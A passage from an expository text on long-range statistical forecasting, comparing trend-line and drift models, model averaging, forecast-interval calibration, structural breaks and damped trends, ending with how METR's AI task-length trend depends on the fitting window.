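Errors in actual one-step forecasts followed a similar pattern and were close to the theory in Hansen's simulations with 50 and 200 observations. He did not check the figure for 20 observations. His boundary roughly agrees with Diebold and Kilian's results, although their forecasts go much further ahead. For a persistence of 0.99, the boundary is 850 observations, and they found that free estimation began to forecast better at about 600. For a persistence of 0.9, it is 85, and in their annual simulation testing first kept its advantage up to 70.

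A false model can therefore forecast better when the series is persistent and the record is short. In Diebold and Kilian's simulations, it has no advantage at a persistence of 0.5, even with 25 observations. At any persistence below one, the advantage disappears once the record is long enough. Diebold and Kilian suspect that much of the advantage comes from the downward bias in estimated persistence, so correcting the bias might reduce the advantage.

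A more powerful test can also make forecasts worse, because it will more often reject the drift model when that model is false but forecasts more accurately.

### Averaging the two models

Hansen is much more critical of testing first than Diebold and Kilian are. He found that it beats free estimation in one-step-ahead forecasts only when persistence is very close to one. Over most of the range it does worse, sometimes by a lot. He argues that Diebold and Kilian missed this by concentrating on cases very close to a unit root or very far from one. However, their results for persistence of 0.9 and 0.97 show the same weakness. Testing first does help at long horizons, where it avoids many explosive forecasts.

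He recommends averaging the two forecasts instead of choosing one. The forecaster fits the model with and without a unit root and calculates

F = T(S₁ − S₀)/S₀

where S₁ is the sum of squared residuals with the unit root imposed and S₀ is the sum without it. The free estimate gets a weight of 1 − 2/F, or zero if F is below 2, and the unit-root model gets the rest. If imposing the unit root raises the sum of squares by a quarter in a record of 20, F is 5 and the free estimate gets 60%. In Hansen's calculations, the average was more accurate than free estimation at every persistence. Even when T(1 − ρ) was 20, it reduced the in-sample error by about 15%.

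Hansen studied forecasts only one step ahead, and the method has a weakness at long horizons. By his figures, F averages about 6.3 when the series has a unit root and a long record, and at that value the free estimate gets 68% of the weight. If that estimate is explosive, the average is explosive too.

Kejriwal and colleagues extended averaging to forecasts several steps ahead. Their method starts at an early date in the record, fits both models to the data up to that date, and forecasts h periods ahead. It repeats this for every later date and uses the weight that would have given the smallest total squared error. In simulations with 100 and 200 observations and horizons up to 12, the method usually forecast more accurately than Hansen's weights. But with 100 observations, Hansen's weights did better at horizons of 6 and 12 when persistence was relatively low and the number of lags was unknown.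 Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that there were too few past forecasts to give a reliable weight.

They also review John Turner's method, which estimates T(1 − ρ) with a correction for bias and uses a threshold to choose between the two forecasts. It did better than testing first.

A short annual record rules out weighting models by their past forecast errors. Kejriwal and colleagues used 20 observations before making their first forecast, so with a fifty-year horizon they would need at least 70 years of data to observe a single error.

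A forecaster can average two forecasts with fixed weights without a record of past forecasts. Suppose the series is either a random walk with drift or a straight line with independent deviations, and the forecaster gives weight w to the forecast from the wrong model and 1 − w to the forecast from the right one. The right forecast's error is uncorrelated with the gap between the two forecasts. Compared with using the right forecast alone, the average therefore adds w² times as much expected squared error as the wrong forecast would. With equal weights, it adds a quarter as much, whichever model is wrong.

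With 20 observations and a forty-year horizon, averaging the drift and trend-line forecasts equally reduces the penalty for wrongly using the drift forecast from 192% to about 50%, and the penalty for wrongly using the trend line from 22% to about 5%. Giving the drift forecast a quarter of the weight and the trend line three quarters limits the penalty to about 12%, whichever model is correct.

A forecaster who minimises expected squared error should instead favour the drift forecast. If a unit root is as likely as not, that forecast should get more than three quarters of the weight, because the trend line's errors on a random walk are much larger in absolute terms. When deviations are persistent, as in the running example, the two forecasts are nearly equally accurate, so the weights matter much less.

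## How wide should the range around a long-range forecast be?

A ministry planning fifty years ahead needs a range as well as a single figure. A *forecast interval* is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 68%. Its *coverage* is how often such intervals contain the outcome, and the intervals are well calibrated if coverage matches the stated probability. Statistical software routinely reports intervals, but it calculates them as though the chosen model were true. A wrong choice of model distorts the interval in opposite directions for the trend line and the drift forecast.

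### Intervals from the wrong model

Clements and Hendry measured the distortion in the estimated growth rate by fitting both models to artificial series. Each series had 100 observations, growth of 2.5% a period, and shocks with a standard deviation of 5%. The table compares the standard error from the usual formula with the actual spread of the estimates, in percentage points of growth per period.

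| Kind of series | Model fitted | Average reported standard error | Actual spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend-stationary | Trend line | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Trend-stationary | Drift | 0.708 | 0.072 |
| Difference-stationary | Drift | 0.496 | 0.468 |
| Difference-stationary | Trend line | 0.043 | 0.515 |

Each model's standard error is about right when the model fits the series. On the wrong series, the drift model's standard error is about ten times too large and the trend line's is about twelve times too small. Both factors grow in proportion to √T, so the standard errors are further off when the record is longer.

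The usual formula for the drift model treats the T yearly changes as unrelated. If the deviations from a line are independent with variance v, each change has variance 2v, and the formula gives 2v/T for the variance of the average change. But the average depends only on the first and last deviations, so its true variance is 2v/T². The formula therefore overstates the variance by a factor of T and the standard error by a factor of √T, which is 10 here.

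The formula gives the trend line's slope a variance of 12s²/T³, where s² is the variance of the residuals. If the series is a random walk with shock variance σ², the residuals around the fitted line have an average variance of about Tσ²/15, so the formula gives 0.8σ²/T². The true variance is 1.2σ²/T, which is 1.5T times as large. The standard error is therefore too small by a factor of √(1.5T), or 12.2 with 100 observations. Clements and Hendry's algebra implies a factor of only √(T/5), or 4.5, because they measure the residuals from the true line. Residuals from the fitted line are smaller because that line follows the random walk, so the reported standard error is smaller too.

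The same mistakes also distort the range around the forecast. In the earlier forty-year example with 20 observations, the trend line's typical error on a random walk was 36% of income, but the usual formula gives about 8%, so a nominal 95% interval contains the outcome only about a third of the time. The drift forecast's typical error on a trend-stationary series was about 8%, but the formula gives 33%. That interval will almost always contain the outcome, but it is four times as wide as it needs to be.

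Clements and Hendry saw the same pattern in British national income from 1870 to 1993. They forecast it 25, 50, 75 and 100 years ahead with conventional 95% intervals. The intervals around the trend line were generally too narrow, and those around the drift forecast were too wide.

### When deviations persist

A trend line can report far too small an error even when the series really is trend-stationary. The usual formula gives a slope variance of 12v/T³, but when deviations have persistence ρ, the variance in a long record approaches 12σ²/[(1 − ρ)²T³]. Since v = σ²/(1 − ρ²), the true variance is larger by a factor of

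(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The same factor reduces the information in a sample mean. It equals 3 for a persistence of 0.5, 9 for 0.8 and 39 for 0.95, so the standard error should be 1.7, 3 or 6.2 times as large as the formula gives.

In a short record the factor is smaller, about 4 for 20 observations and ρ = 0.8, but the residuals also understate the size of the deviations. The fitted line absorbs much of the slow movement, so the residual variance averages only half the true variance of the deviations. In the running example, the software would report a slope error of about 0.0014 a year instead of 0.0039. Fifty years ahead, it would report a typical forecast error of 9% of income instead of 24%, and a nominal 68% interval would contain the outcome less than a third of the time.

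A forecaster could estimate ρ and multiply the variance by the factor above. But short records bias the estimate downward. In the running example, it averages about 0.54, which gives a factor of 3.3 instead of 9. The correction also assumes that persistence takes this one form. To be safe against several forms, an interval has to account for the forecaster's uncertainty about which is right.

### Müller and Watson's method

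*Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) develops intervals of this kind for the average of a series over the whole horizon, such as average yearly growth over the next 25 years. An average over many years is approximately normally distributed even when the yearly figures are not. Multiplying average growth by h and adding the result to the last observation gives the logarithm of the level at the end of the horizon.

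They then compress the record into its mean and a few slow cosine waves. The j-th wave is

√2 cos[πj(t − ½)/T]

and it completes one cycle in 2T/j periods. Multiplying each observation by the value of the wave at that date, and averaging the results, measures how much the series moves at that speed. Müller and Watson use twelve waves. For American data from 1947 to 2014, their cycles last between 136 and 11 years.

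They discard all faster movements, because a model that describes booms and recessions well may be wrong about changes over decades. Using 24 waves would make the intervals about 8% narrower on average, but the forecaster would have to trust the same model of persistence at higher frequencies too.

In the simplest case, growth is stationary and its correlations die out quickly. The twelve wave coefficients are then uncorrelated and have equal variances. T times their average square estimates the *long-run variance* of growth, s², which is the variance of one year's growth plus all its covariances with growth in other years. The interval for average growth is

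average past growth ± t × s√(1/T + 1/h)

where t comes from Student's distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, which allows for estimating s from only twelve numbers. For the level, the variance becomes s²(h + h²/T). This is the drift forecast's error formula, with the long-run variance in place of the variance of a single shock.

A short record supplies few slow waves. Lunsford and West, who tested the method, used about one wave for every six years of data, so the ministry's twenty years would give it three. Suppose growth averaged 3% over those years and s is also 3%. The typical error fifty years ahead is then 40% of income. With three waves, a 90% interval extends 2.35 typical errors either way, instead of the 1.64 of a normal distribution, so the interval for income runs from 1.8 to 11.4 times its present level. This assumes that average growth itself doesn't drift, and allowing for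 drift would widen the range.

Müller and Watson drop that assumption by letting the memory parameter of growth, δ, take any value from −0.4 to 1. Growth has short memory at δ = 0 and follows a random walk at δ = 1. When δ is negative, slow growth tends to follow fast growth, so the level partly returns to a trend line.

The choice of δ changes both the width and the centre of the interval. Values from −0.4 to 0.2 all fit the record of American income per person reasonably well. That record ended in 2014, a few years after a severe recession. With a positive δ, the recent slow growth partly continues, so the forecast for the next 25 years is below-average growth. With δ = −0.4, the economy has to catch up with its earlier path, so the forecast is above-average growth.

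They therefore average over the possible values of δ. They start by treating every value in the range as equally likely, give more weight to those that fit the twelve waves better, and combine the resulting forecast distributions. The resulting Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average across the range, but not at every value of δ. When the horizon is half the length of the record, a nominal 67% interval covers the outcome only 55% of the time at the worst δ, and a nominal 90% interval covers it 81% of the time.

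In the last step, Müller and Watson add two further kinds of persistence, a mean that wanders slowly beneath short-lived noise and a growth rate that returns very slowly to its average. They then widen the Bayesian intervals until the coverage reaches the stated level for every combination, while keeping the average length as small as possible. The wandering mean is the hardest case because noise hides the slow movement, as in Gourieroux and Jasiak's simulated series.

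The table gives their results for average yearly growth in American income per person after 2014, in percent.

| Interval | Next 25 years | Next 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 67%, Bayesian | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| 67%, widened | 1.2 to 2.6 | 0.5 to 2.4 |
| 90%, Bayesian | 0.7 to 3.0 | 0.9 to 2.7 |
| 90%, widened | −0.3 to 3.0 | −0.9 to 3.2 |

The Bayesian intervals for average growth get narrower as the horizon grows, because good and bad years partly cancel in a longer average, but the range for the level of income still gets wider. Over 75 years, the 67% Bayesian interval implies that income will multiply by between 3 and 6, while the widened 90% interval runs from a halving to an elevenfold rise. Widening mostly lowers the bottom of the range, since it allows that the slow growth before 2014 may last.

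In 2005, the Congressional Budget Office, which makes long-range forecasts for the American legislature, published an 80% interval for 75-year growth. It was close to Müller and Watson's 80% Bayesian interval of 1.3% to 2.5%. They attribute the agreement to two offsetting errors. The office treated its estimates of average growth and volatility as exact, which made its interval too narrow, and it ignored any tendency for growth to reverse, which made it too wide.

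### Do such intervals cover the outcome?

Seventy years of data allow hardly any independent checks of a 25-year forecast. Müller and Watson therefore tested their method on daily financial data, using 260 days to forecast the average over the next 130. The horizon is half as long as the record, as it would be for a forecast of about 34 years from their post-war data. They had 178 separate test periods for American share returns and 115 for the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills. The squared returns in the table measure volatility, which is more persistent than the returns themselves.

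| Nominal 90% interval | Share returns | Squared returns | Treasury bill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short memory assumed | 88% | 69% | 24% |
| Bayesian | 92% | 84% | 73% |
| Widened | 93% | 88% | 85% |

The simple interval does about as well as the others for returns, which have little persistence. It covers far too few outcomes for the interest rate, and widening it recovers most of the missing coverage. This is strong evidence that an interval needs to allow for persistence, though interest rates over half a year may not behave like income over half a century.

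In *Long-Term Prediction Intervals of Economic Time Series*, Chudý, Karmakar and Wu tested a simpler method, which averages every run of past values that has the same length as the horizon and uses the spread of these averages as the interval. With 260 observations and a horizon of 130, there are 131 such runs, but at most two that do not overlap. In 10,000 simulated series with a persistence of 0.6, the nominal 90% interval contained the outcome about 48% of the time. Coverage rose by about 30 percentage points when they resampled blocks of the data to create more artificial records and smoothed the resulting distribution. Even with these changes, coverage stayed well below the nominal level when the series had both long memory and frequent extreme shocks.

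On the same kinds of financial data that Müller and Watson used, which intervals did better depended on the series. For share returns, Müller and Watson's widened intervals covered more than the stated percentage of outcomes but were twice as wide as the adjusted simple ones, which covered too few. For the Treasury bill rate, the adjusted simple intervals were both narrower and better at covering the outcome, but Chudý and colleagues had to assume in advance that the rate had a unit root to get this result. They also note that intervals from exponential smoothing, a common business forecasting method, often become too wide to be informative at long horizons.

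### A test on 150 years of economic data

Lunsford and West ran the broadest test on economic data. They collected 136 annual series, covering ten variables in 7 to 18 countries each, most running from the 1870s to 2020. For each series they took the first 48 years, forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, and recorded whether the outcome fell inside a 68% interval. They then moved forward one year and repeated this until the data ran out. They tested each series twice, once with a moving window of 48 years and once with a record that grew each year, which gave 272 coverage rates for each model and horizon.

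They chose 68% intervals because outcomes outside a 90% or 95% interval are too rare to count reliably in so short a history. Even a 150-year series contains at most ten non-overlapping forecasts at a 10-year horizon, four at 25 years and two at 50.

Lunsford and West's autoregressive model assumes that the variable returns to a constant mean. They estimate its persistence and correct the estimate for bias. If the corrected estimate is one or more, they use a random walk instead. The random-walk model has no drift, so it forecasts that the latest value will continue. They call six of the variables plausibly stationary and four plausibly non-stationary. The table gives the median coverage for each group, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

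| Model and type of variable | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, stationary | 70% (61–80) | 66% (53–78) | 54% (28–80) |
| Random walk, stationary | 95% (90–97) | 98% (95–99) | 100% (98–100) |
| Autoregressive, non-stationary | 55% (45–65) | 40% (27–58) | 31% (24–50) |
| Random walk, non-stationary | 70% (58–77) | 72% (39–84) | 78% (44–89) |

The autoregressive model is reasonably well calibrated for stationary variables up to 25 years ahead. Müller and Watson's Bayesian method is too, with median coverage rates of 73% and 67%. For non-stationary variables, the random walk has about the right median coverage at 10 and 25 years, but its coverage at 25 years varies widely between series.

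Lunsford and West (2024) break these results down by variable in *Online-Only Appendix for An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*. The first six variables in the table are the plausibly stationary ones. Each cell gives the median coverage in percent at 10, 25 and 50 years.

| Variable | Autoregressive | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | 70 / 72 / 58 | 96 / 99 / 100 |
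| Growth in labour productivity | 63 / 59 / 58 | 97 / 99 / 100 |
| Inflation | 79 / 67 / 53 | 95 / 97 / 98 |
| Growth in the money supply | 66 / 65 / 56 | 94 / 99 / 99 |
| Population growth | 70 / 67 / 55 | 88 / 94 / 96 |
| Share returns | 72 / 63 / 54 | 90 / 96 / 100 |
| Short-term interest rates | 46 / 30 / 26 | 66 / 48 / 62 |
| Long-term interest rates | 43 / 25 / 26 | 46 / 24 / 29 |
| Real exchange rates | 65 / 56 / 44 | 75 / 82 / 87 |
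| Investment as a share of GDP | 62 / 59 / 38 | 74 / 83 / 55 |

The random walk's median coverage for non-stationary variables is good, close to 68%, partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Its 25-year intervals for long-term interest rates contain the outcome only about a quarter of the time, while its intervals for real exchange rates are too wide.

Coverage near 100% is also a bad sign, because it suggests that the intervals are too wide. A random-walk model of a growth rate projects last year's growth forward indefinitely, which is the same as differencing the level twice. For stationary variables, its intervals are typically 6.6 times as wide as those of a constant-mean model at 10 years, and 24 times as wide at 50.

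Lunsford and West used the *Winkler score* to weigh width against misses. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside it. For a 68% interval, the penalty is 6.25 times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end. Lower scores are better. For stationary variables, the autoregressive model scored about the same as the constant-mean model at every horizon, because smaller penalties offset the extra width of its intervals. The random walk's median score was about three times as high at 10 years and eight times as high at 50.

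### Fifty years ahead

At 50 years, no model was well calibrated for either type of variable. The autoregressive model's forecasts for stationary variables were also usually too low. If its forecast distributions had been right, 20% of outcomes would have fallen in the top fifth and 20% in the bottom fifth, but 43% fell in the top fifth and only 10% in the bottom. Widening the intervals on both sides would raise coverage but would not correct this bias.

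This result rests on little independent evidence. Each series provides at most two separate fifty-year periods, and countries went through the same world wars and post-war boom, so their forecast errors tended to coincide. The test can show that standard intervals failed over this century and a half, but it is too small to measure how much wider they should have been. A forecaster with one short series cannot run even this test, which is one reason to base the range on forecast errors from other series, as some forecasters of technology costs do.

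All these figures come from the September 2024 version, in whose abstract Lunsford and West wrote that no model appears well calibrated at 50 years. They left that sentence out of the abstract of the February 2026 version, issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research and since published in the *Journal of Econometrics*, but kept their conclusions about 10 and 25 years.

The test does cover the drift forecast for income, because Lunsford and West forecast trending variables as growth rates, so their constant-mean model amounts to a random walk with drift in the level. For income per person, the median coverage of the model's 68% intervals was 65% at 10 years, 70% at 25 and 43% at 50. Lunsford and West also report that Clive Granger and Yongil Jeon, using the same kind of forecast in 2007, found that GDP almost always fell inside 90% intervals 10 and 15 years ahead.

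None of the six models contains a deterministic trend, so the test does not directly measure how well a trend line forecasts. If income returned to a fixed trend line, fluctuations in its growth rate would cancel completely over time, which is equivalent to a δ of −1. Müller and Watson only allow values of δ down to −0.4, so in that case their intervals would tend to be too wide at long horizons. The poor coverage at 50 years is therefore a reason for caution about intervals built from past growth rates, but it does not show how well a trend line would do with a standard error corrected for persistence.

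## What if the trend bends or breaks?

The forecasts compared so far all extend one trend, with the same shape and slope, from the start of the record to the forecast horizon. But growth may be slowing so gradually that the data still look straight, or a war or crisis may have moved the series onto a different line. Both problems are often hard to detect with twenty observations.

### Two curves through the same data

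Suppose a series follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

3/(1 + 2e^(−0.055t))

Over twenty years, from t = 0 to t = 19, the series rises from 1 to 1.76 on its way to a ceiling of 3. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms gives growth of 0.030 a year, as in the running example. The line stays within about 2% of the curve during the record but diverges from it later.

| Years ahead | Exponential trend | Logistic curve | Ratio |
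|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.09 | 1.96 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 3.27 | 2.43 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 7.99 | 2.87 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 35.4 | 2.99 | 12 |

If the series also has independent deviations of 5%, the estimated curvature is on average only about one standard error from zero, half of what forecasters usually require. Persistent deviations make the bend even harder to detect. Fitting the logistic curve instead does not help, because the data constrain the ceiling only weakly. Even if the true trend were straight, a typical record of this kind could not rule out a ceiling only 25% above the latest value.

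The forecaster therefore has to choose the trend's shape mostly on other grounds, such as whether the quantity has a limit. A market share cannot exceed 100%, so an exponential trend in it must eventually fail, but income per person has no such obvious limit.

### How one break can pass for a unit root

Suppose another twenty-year series grows by 0.03 a year, but its level drops by 0.20 after the tenth year, with no other deviations. A single line fitted to all twenty values has a slope of only 0.015. The residuals climb from −0.04 to 0.09, drop to −0.09 at the break, and climb again to 0.04.

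Neighbouring residuals are mostly similar, so regressing each residual on the one before gives a persistence of 0.60. That is high for twenty observations, since Tanizaki's correction raises even an estimate of 0.5 to 0.85. The forecaster would probably conclude that the series has a unit root or nearly one, when in fact there was only one shock, and it was permanent.

Pierre Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that standard tests often fail to reject a unit root in a trend-stationary series with one break. He re-examined the 14 American series that Nelson and Plosser had studied, allowing for a fall in level at the crash of 1929. For post-war output, he allowed for a lower slope after the oil shock of 1973. He could then reject a unit root in 11 of the 14 series. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews objected in 1992 that Perron had chosen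 the break dates knowing what had happened. When they estimated the break date from the data and adjusted the test accordingly, they found weaker evidence against unit roots.

The dispute affects the point forecast less than the range around it, because under either account the forecaster should start from the new level. A trend line with one past break gives a narrow range only if the forecaster assumes no more breaks will come. If a break of about 0.20, up or down, arrives every fifty years on average, breaks add 0.20²/50, or 0.0008, to the forecast-error variance for each year of the horizon. A random walk with yearly shocks of 2.8% adds the same amount. Over a long horizon, rare large breaks and frequent small permanent shocks therefore imply similar uncertainty.

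### After a shift, the best forecast may not be best

The proof that no forecast can beat the conditional expectation assumes that the outcome will, on average, equal that expectation. This is true only if the future follows the distribution the forecaster used to calculate the expectation. Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future*, explain how this assumption fails after a *location shift*, a sudden change in the level to which a series returns. A model that described the past correctly can then forecast worse than a crude one.

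Suppose the trend line moves by δ just before the last observation, and the forecaster knows the old line and the persistence ρ but not that the line has moved. The stationary-deviation forecast treats the whole gap from the old line as temporary, so on average it misses by

δ(1 − ρ^h)

With ρ = 0.8, that is 20% of the shift one year ahead, 67% five years ahead and 99% twenty years ahead. The forecaster will repeat the mistake every year until someone revises the line. Castle and Hendry show a series of forecasts of American GDP, each running eight quarters ahead, around the recession that began in 2007. The forecasts kept heading back towards the old path while output fell. Castle and Hendry call this a "hedgehog" graph because the forecasts stick out from the data like spines.

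A forecaster could instead start from the last value and add the slope, b, for each year ahead. If the slope is known and the deviations have variance v, the mean squared errors are:

- stationary-deviation forecast: v(1 − ρ^(2h)) + δ²(1 − ρ^h)²
- last value plus slope: 2v(1 − ρ^h)

The first minus the second is (δ² − v)(1 − ρ^h)². So starting from the last value is better at every horizon, whatever the persistence, once the shift exceeds one standard deviation of the deviations, which is 5% of income in the running example.

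Differencing allows a quick recovery because a jump in the level is one unusual yearly change, and the changes after it are normal. A trend line is fitted to all the old observations as well as the new ones, so it needs many new ones before it moves. The table shows how much of a shift each forecast includes when the shift follows twenty ordinary years and the forecaster keeps using the whole record, where 100% is the correct figure.

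| What changed | Trend line, 1 year ahead | Drift, 1 year ahead | Trend line, 20 years ahead | Drift, 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, 1 new value so far | 19% | 105% | 44% | 200% |
| Level, 5 new values | 70% | 104% | 143% | 183% |
| Level, 10 new values | 102% | 103% | 187% | 169% |
| Slope, 5 new values | 37% | 87% | 18% | 37% |
| Slope, 10 new values | 56% | 94% | 38% | 56% |

After a jump in level, the drift forecast of next year's value is nearly right immediately, while the line takes about ten years to catch up. But the drift forecast includes the jump in the average change, so it implies another jump of the same size over the next twenty years. A forecaster who recognises the jump can leave that year out of the average. After a change in slope, the drift forecast adapts faster than the line at both horizons, but even ten years after the change, its forecast for twenty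 years ahead includes only about half of the effect.

Castle and Hendry discuss two ways to repair a fitted model after a shift. One is to add a variable that switches on at the date of the shift. The other, *intercept correction*, adds a recent forecast error to the new forecast. For a trend line, this can mean keeping the fitted slope and starting from the last value. In one-step forecasts of British GDP for 2008 to 2012, a forecasting device designed to adapt quickly had a much smaller bias and mean squared error than a conventional one. But adapting quickly widens the forecast interval and, when no shift has occurred, carries a temporary deviation forward as if it were permanent.

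They also warn that growth forecasts can look accurate while the levels they imply drift away from the data. In their artificial example, only a couple of growth rates rose above the 95% interval, but the forecasts of the level were soon consistently too low. A forecaster should therefore also add up the forecast growth rates and compare the resulting levels with the data.

None of these repairs helps with a shift that happens after the forecast is made, and over fifty years most of the danger comes from such shifts. Trends do sometimes hold. Castle and Hendry extended a straight trend in the logarithm of GDP from 1990, and almost all the outcomes up to 2016 lay within the forecast's fairly narrow interval.

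### Letting the slope wander

A forecaster can allow for future changes in growth by treating the slope as a random walk too:

y_t = y_{t−1} + b_{t−1} + ε_t

b_t = b_{t−1} + η_t

The yearly shocks ε_t have variance σ², and the slope shocks η_t have variance ω². Since nobody can predict which way the slope will turn, the best forecast carries the current slope forward:

y_T + hb_T

The error grows much faster than in a model with a fixed slope. A slope shock in the first year ahead changes growth in every later year, so by the horizon it has moved the level by h − 1 times its own size. The next slope shock moves it by h − 2 times its size, and so on. Adding the squares gives a forecast-error variance of

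hσ² + ω²h(h − 1)(2h − 1)/6

At long horizons the second term is close to ω²h³/3. An error in the estimate of today's slope adds its own variance times h².

For example, let the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 3% of income, and let the growth rate wander by 0.1 percentage points a year. If the forecaster knows today's slope, the typical errors in the logarithm of income are:

| Horizon | From yearly shocks | From the wandering slope | Together |
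|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Changes in the trend's slope add little to the forecast variance at twenty years, account for about half of it at fifty, and make up most of it at a hundred. A short record would not reveal these changes, because over twenty years the slope typically moves by 0.45 percentage points, less than the 0.67-point standard error of average growth. The forecaster has to decide how much change in the slope to allow for, and that decision largely determines the width of a hundred-year range.

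### Damping the trend

Carrying the current slope forward indefinitely is risky if recent data made it unusually steep. A standard method in business forecasting, devised by Charles Holt, has this problem. It keeps running estimates of the level and the slope, updates both with each new observation, and extends the latest slope in a straight line. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, noted that methods with linear trends typically overshot the data at long horizons. They multiplied the slope by a damping factor, φ, at each step:

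ℓ_t = αy_t + (1 − α)(ℓ_{t−1} + φb_{t−1})

b_t = γ(ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}) + (1 − γ)φb_{t−1}

Here ℓ_t is the estimated level, b_t is the estimated slope, and α and γ control how strongly new data change them. The forecast is

ℓ_T + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)b_T

This is Holt's method when φ = 1, and the forecast is flat when φ = 0. For values in between, the total forecast rise approaches φ/(1 − φ) times the current slope, or nine times the slope when φ = 0.9. The table shows the results for current growth of 0.03 a year, as multiples of today's estimated level.

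| Horizon | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.98 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 1.82 |
| 50 | 1.31 | 2.55 | 4.48 |
| 100 | 1.31 | 3.58 | 20.1 |

Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on the 1,001 series of the M1 competition. Damping reduced the average error from 8.7% to 8.3% one period ahead and from 24.8% to 21.7% eighteen periods ahead. The improvement came mainly from quarterly and monthly series. In a subset of 111 series, the fitted φ was below one for only about a fifth of the yearly series, and damping made little difference on these. As in Inder and Snyder's test, the yearly forecasts stopped at six years, far short of fifty.

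Damping also makes a strong claim about the distant future, namely that growth eventually stops. For the sales of a product that most households already own, this may be sensible. For national income, growth could instead fade towards a long-run rate g:

y_T + hg + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)(b_T − g)

This is the drift forecast with a correction for recent momentum, and it becomes the damped trend when g = 0. If φ is 0.9, g matters much more than φ over fifty years. The forecaster needs a defensible value for g, and a short record is a poor source for one.

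### When known causes oppose the trend

A forecaster sometimes knows something about the causes of a trend that is not in the data. Armstrong and Collopy (1993), in *Causal Forces*, proposed a simple way to use this knowledge. The forecaster first judges how the main causes affect the series. They may push it up or down regardless of its recent path, reinforce the existing trend, oppose that trend, or pull the series towards an average. A firm's inventories, for instance, meet opposition whether they rise or fall, because large stocks are expensive and small ones leave customers waiting.

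If a trend runs against these causes, the rule is to forecast the last value, y_T, for every future date instead of extrapolating. If the trend and the causes agree, the forecaster extrapolates as usual.

Armstrong and Collopy tried the rule on 126 annual series from the M1 competition, of which 20 had trends that ran against the causes. On those 20 series, they compared the last value with Holt's linear method:

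| Horizon | Median error, Holt's method | Median error, last value | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8.3% | 6.8% | 18% |
| Six years | 19.9% | 11.9% | 40% |

Twenty series is a small sample, and the result depends on how one measures error. When Armstrong and Collopy divided each of Holt's errors by the error of the last value and took the geometric mean, Holt's method was about 10% more accurate at six years. The evidence for the last value is stronger in four other collections, covering Chinese epidemics, product sales, American navy staffing, and various economic and demographic series. The last value was more accurate in all four, with errors about 17% smaller one period ahead and 43% smaller at the longest horizons, six years or eighteen quarters. Many of these forecasts overlapped, though, so there were far fewer independent tests than forecasts.

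For a ministry forecasting income, the rule usually changes nothing, because the causes and the trend both point upwards. It would matter if income had fallen for twenty years but the forecaster expected investment and education to raise it. The rule would then replace a forecast of further decline with a flat one. It gives only a direction, so it does not help to decide whether income will grow by 1% or 3% a year.

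### How many past years to use

If the trend has changed, old observations may mislead. Armstrong and Collopy judged the early data irrelevant in about a third of the 79 series whose causal forces were clear, even though a typical series in their sample had only about twenty values. But discarding data makes the estimate of the slope less precise, so the forecaster has to weigh the lost precision against the bias from keeping old observations.

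Take the drift forecast, with n yearly changes of which the last m come after a change of κ in the growth rate. If the forecaster uses only the recent changes, the variance of the estimated slope is σ²/m. If the forecaster uses them all, it falls to σ²/n, but the slope has a bias of κ(n − m)/n. Using all the data gives the smaller mean squared error when

κ² < σ²n/[m(n − m)]

Suppose a forecaster has fifty years of data, yearly changes have a standard deviation of 3%, and average growth changed ten years ago. The forecaster should still use all fifty years unless average growth changed by more than about 1.1 percentage points. That is a large change for an economy growing at 2% or 3%, so a forecaster who only suspects a break should usually keep the old data.

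If the slope wanders gradually, an average of the last N changes misses today's slope with a variance of roughly

σ²/N + ω²N/3

The first part of the slope error falls as the window lengthens, and the second rises. The best window is √3 × σ/ω, which is 52 years if the slope wanders by 0.1 percentage points a year and 17 years if it wanders by 0.3. The horizon does not appear in the formula because it multiplies both parts by the same factor. A more distant target date is therefore not in itself a reason to use a longer history, at least for this model.

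Discarding data reduces precision more for a trend line with independent deviations than for a drift forecast, because the variance of the trend line's slope is proportional to 1/T³. Cutting the record from fifty years to ten multiplies that variance by about 125, compared with 5 for the variance of the estimated drift. Forecasters may also be tempted to pick the window whose slope looks most plausible, and the reported standard error doesn't account for that choice.

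### The length of tasks that AI can complete

A widely cited forecast about artificial intelligence depended heavily on which years of data were used to fit the trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long skilled people need for them and estimates the task length at which a given AI model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted an exponential trend to models released over about six years and found that this length doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Their extrapolation reached one-month tasks, or 167 working hours, in mid-2029. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, and the trend for 2024 and early 2025 moved the date for one-month tasks to about 2027.

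So far the shorter window has done better. Starting from the 110-minute time horizon of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, the six-year slope implied about five hours by February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that month, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days.

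By May 2026 the models were becoming too capable for the test, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR added much longer tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress was still exponential on some abilities but weaker on tasks that need judgement.

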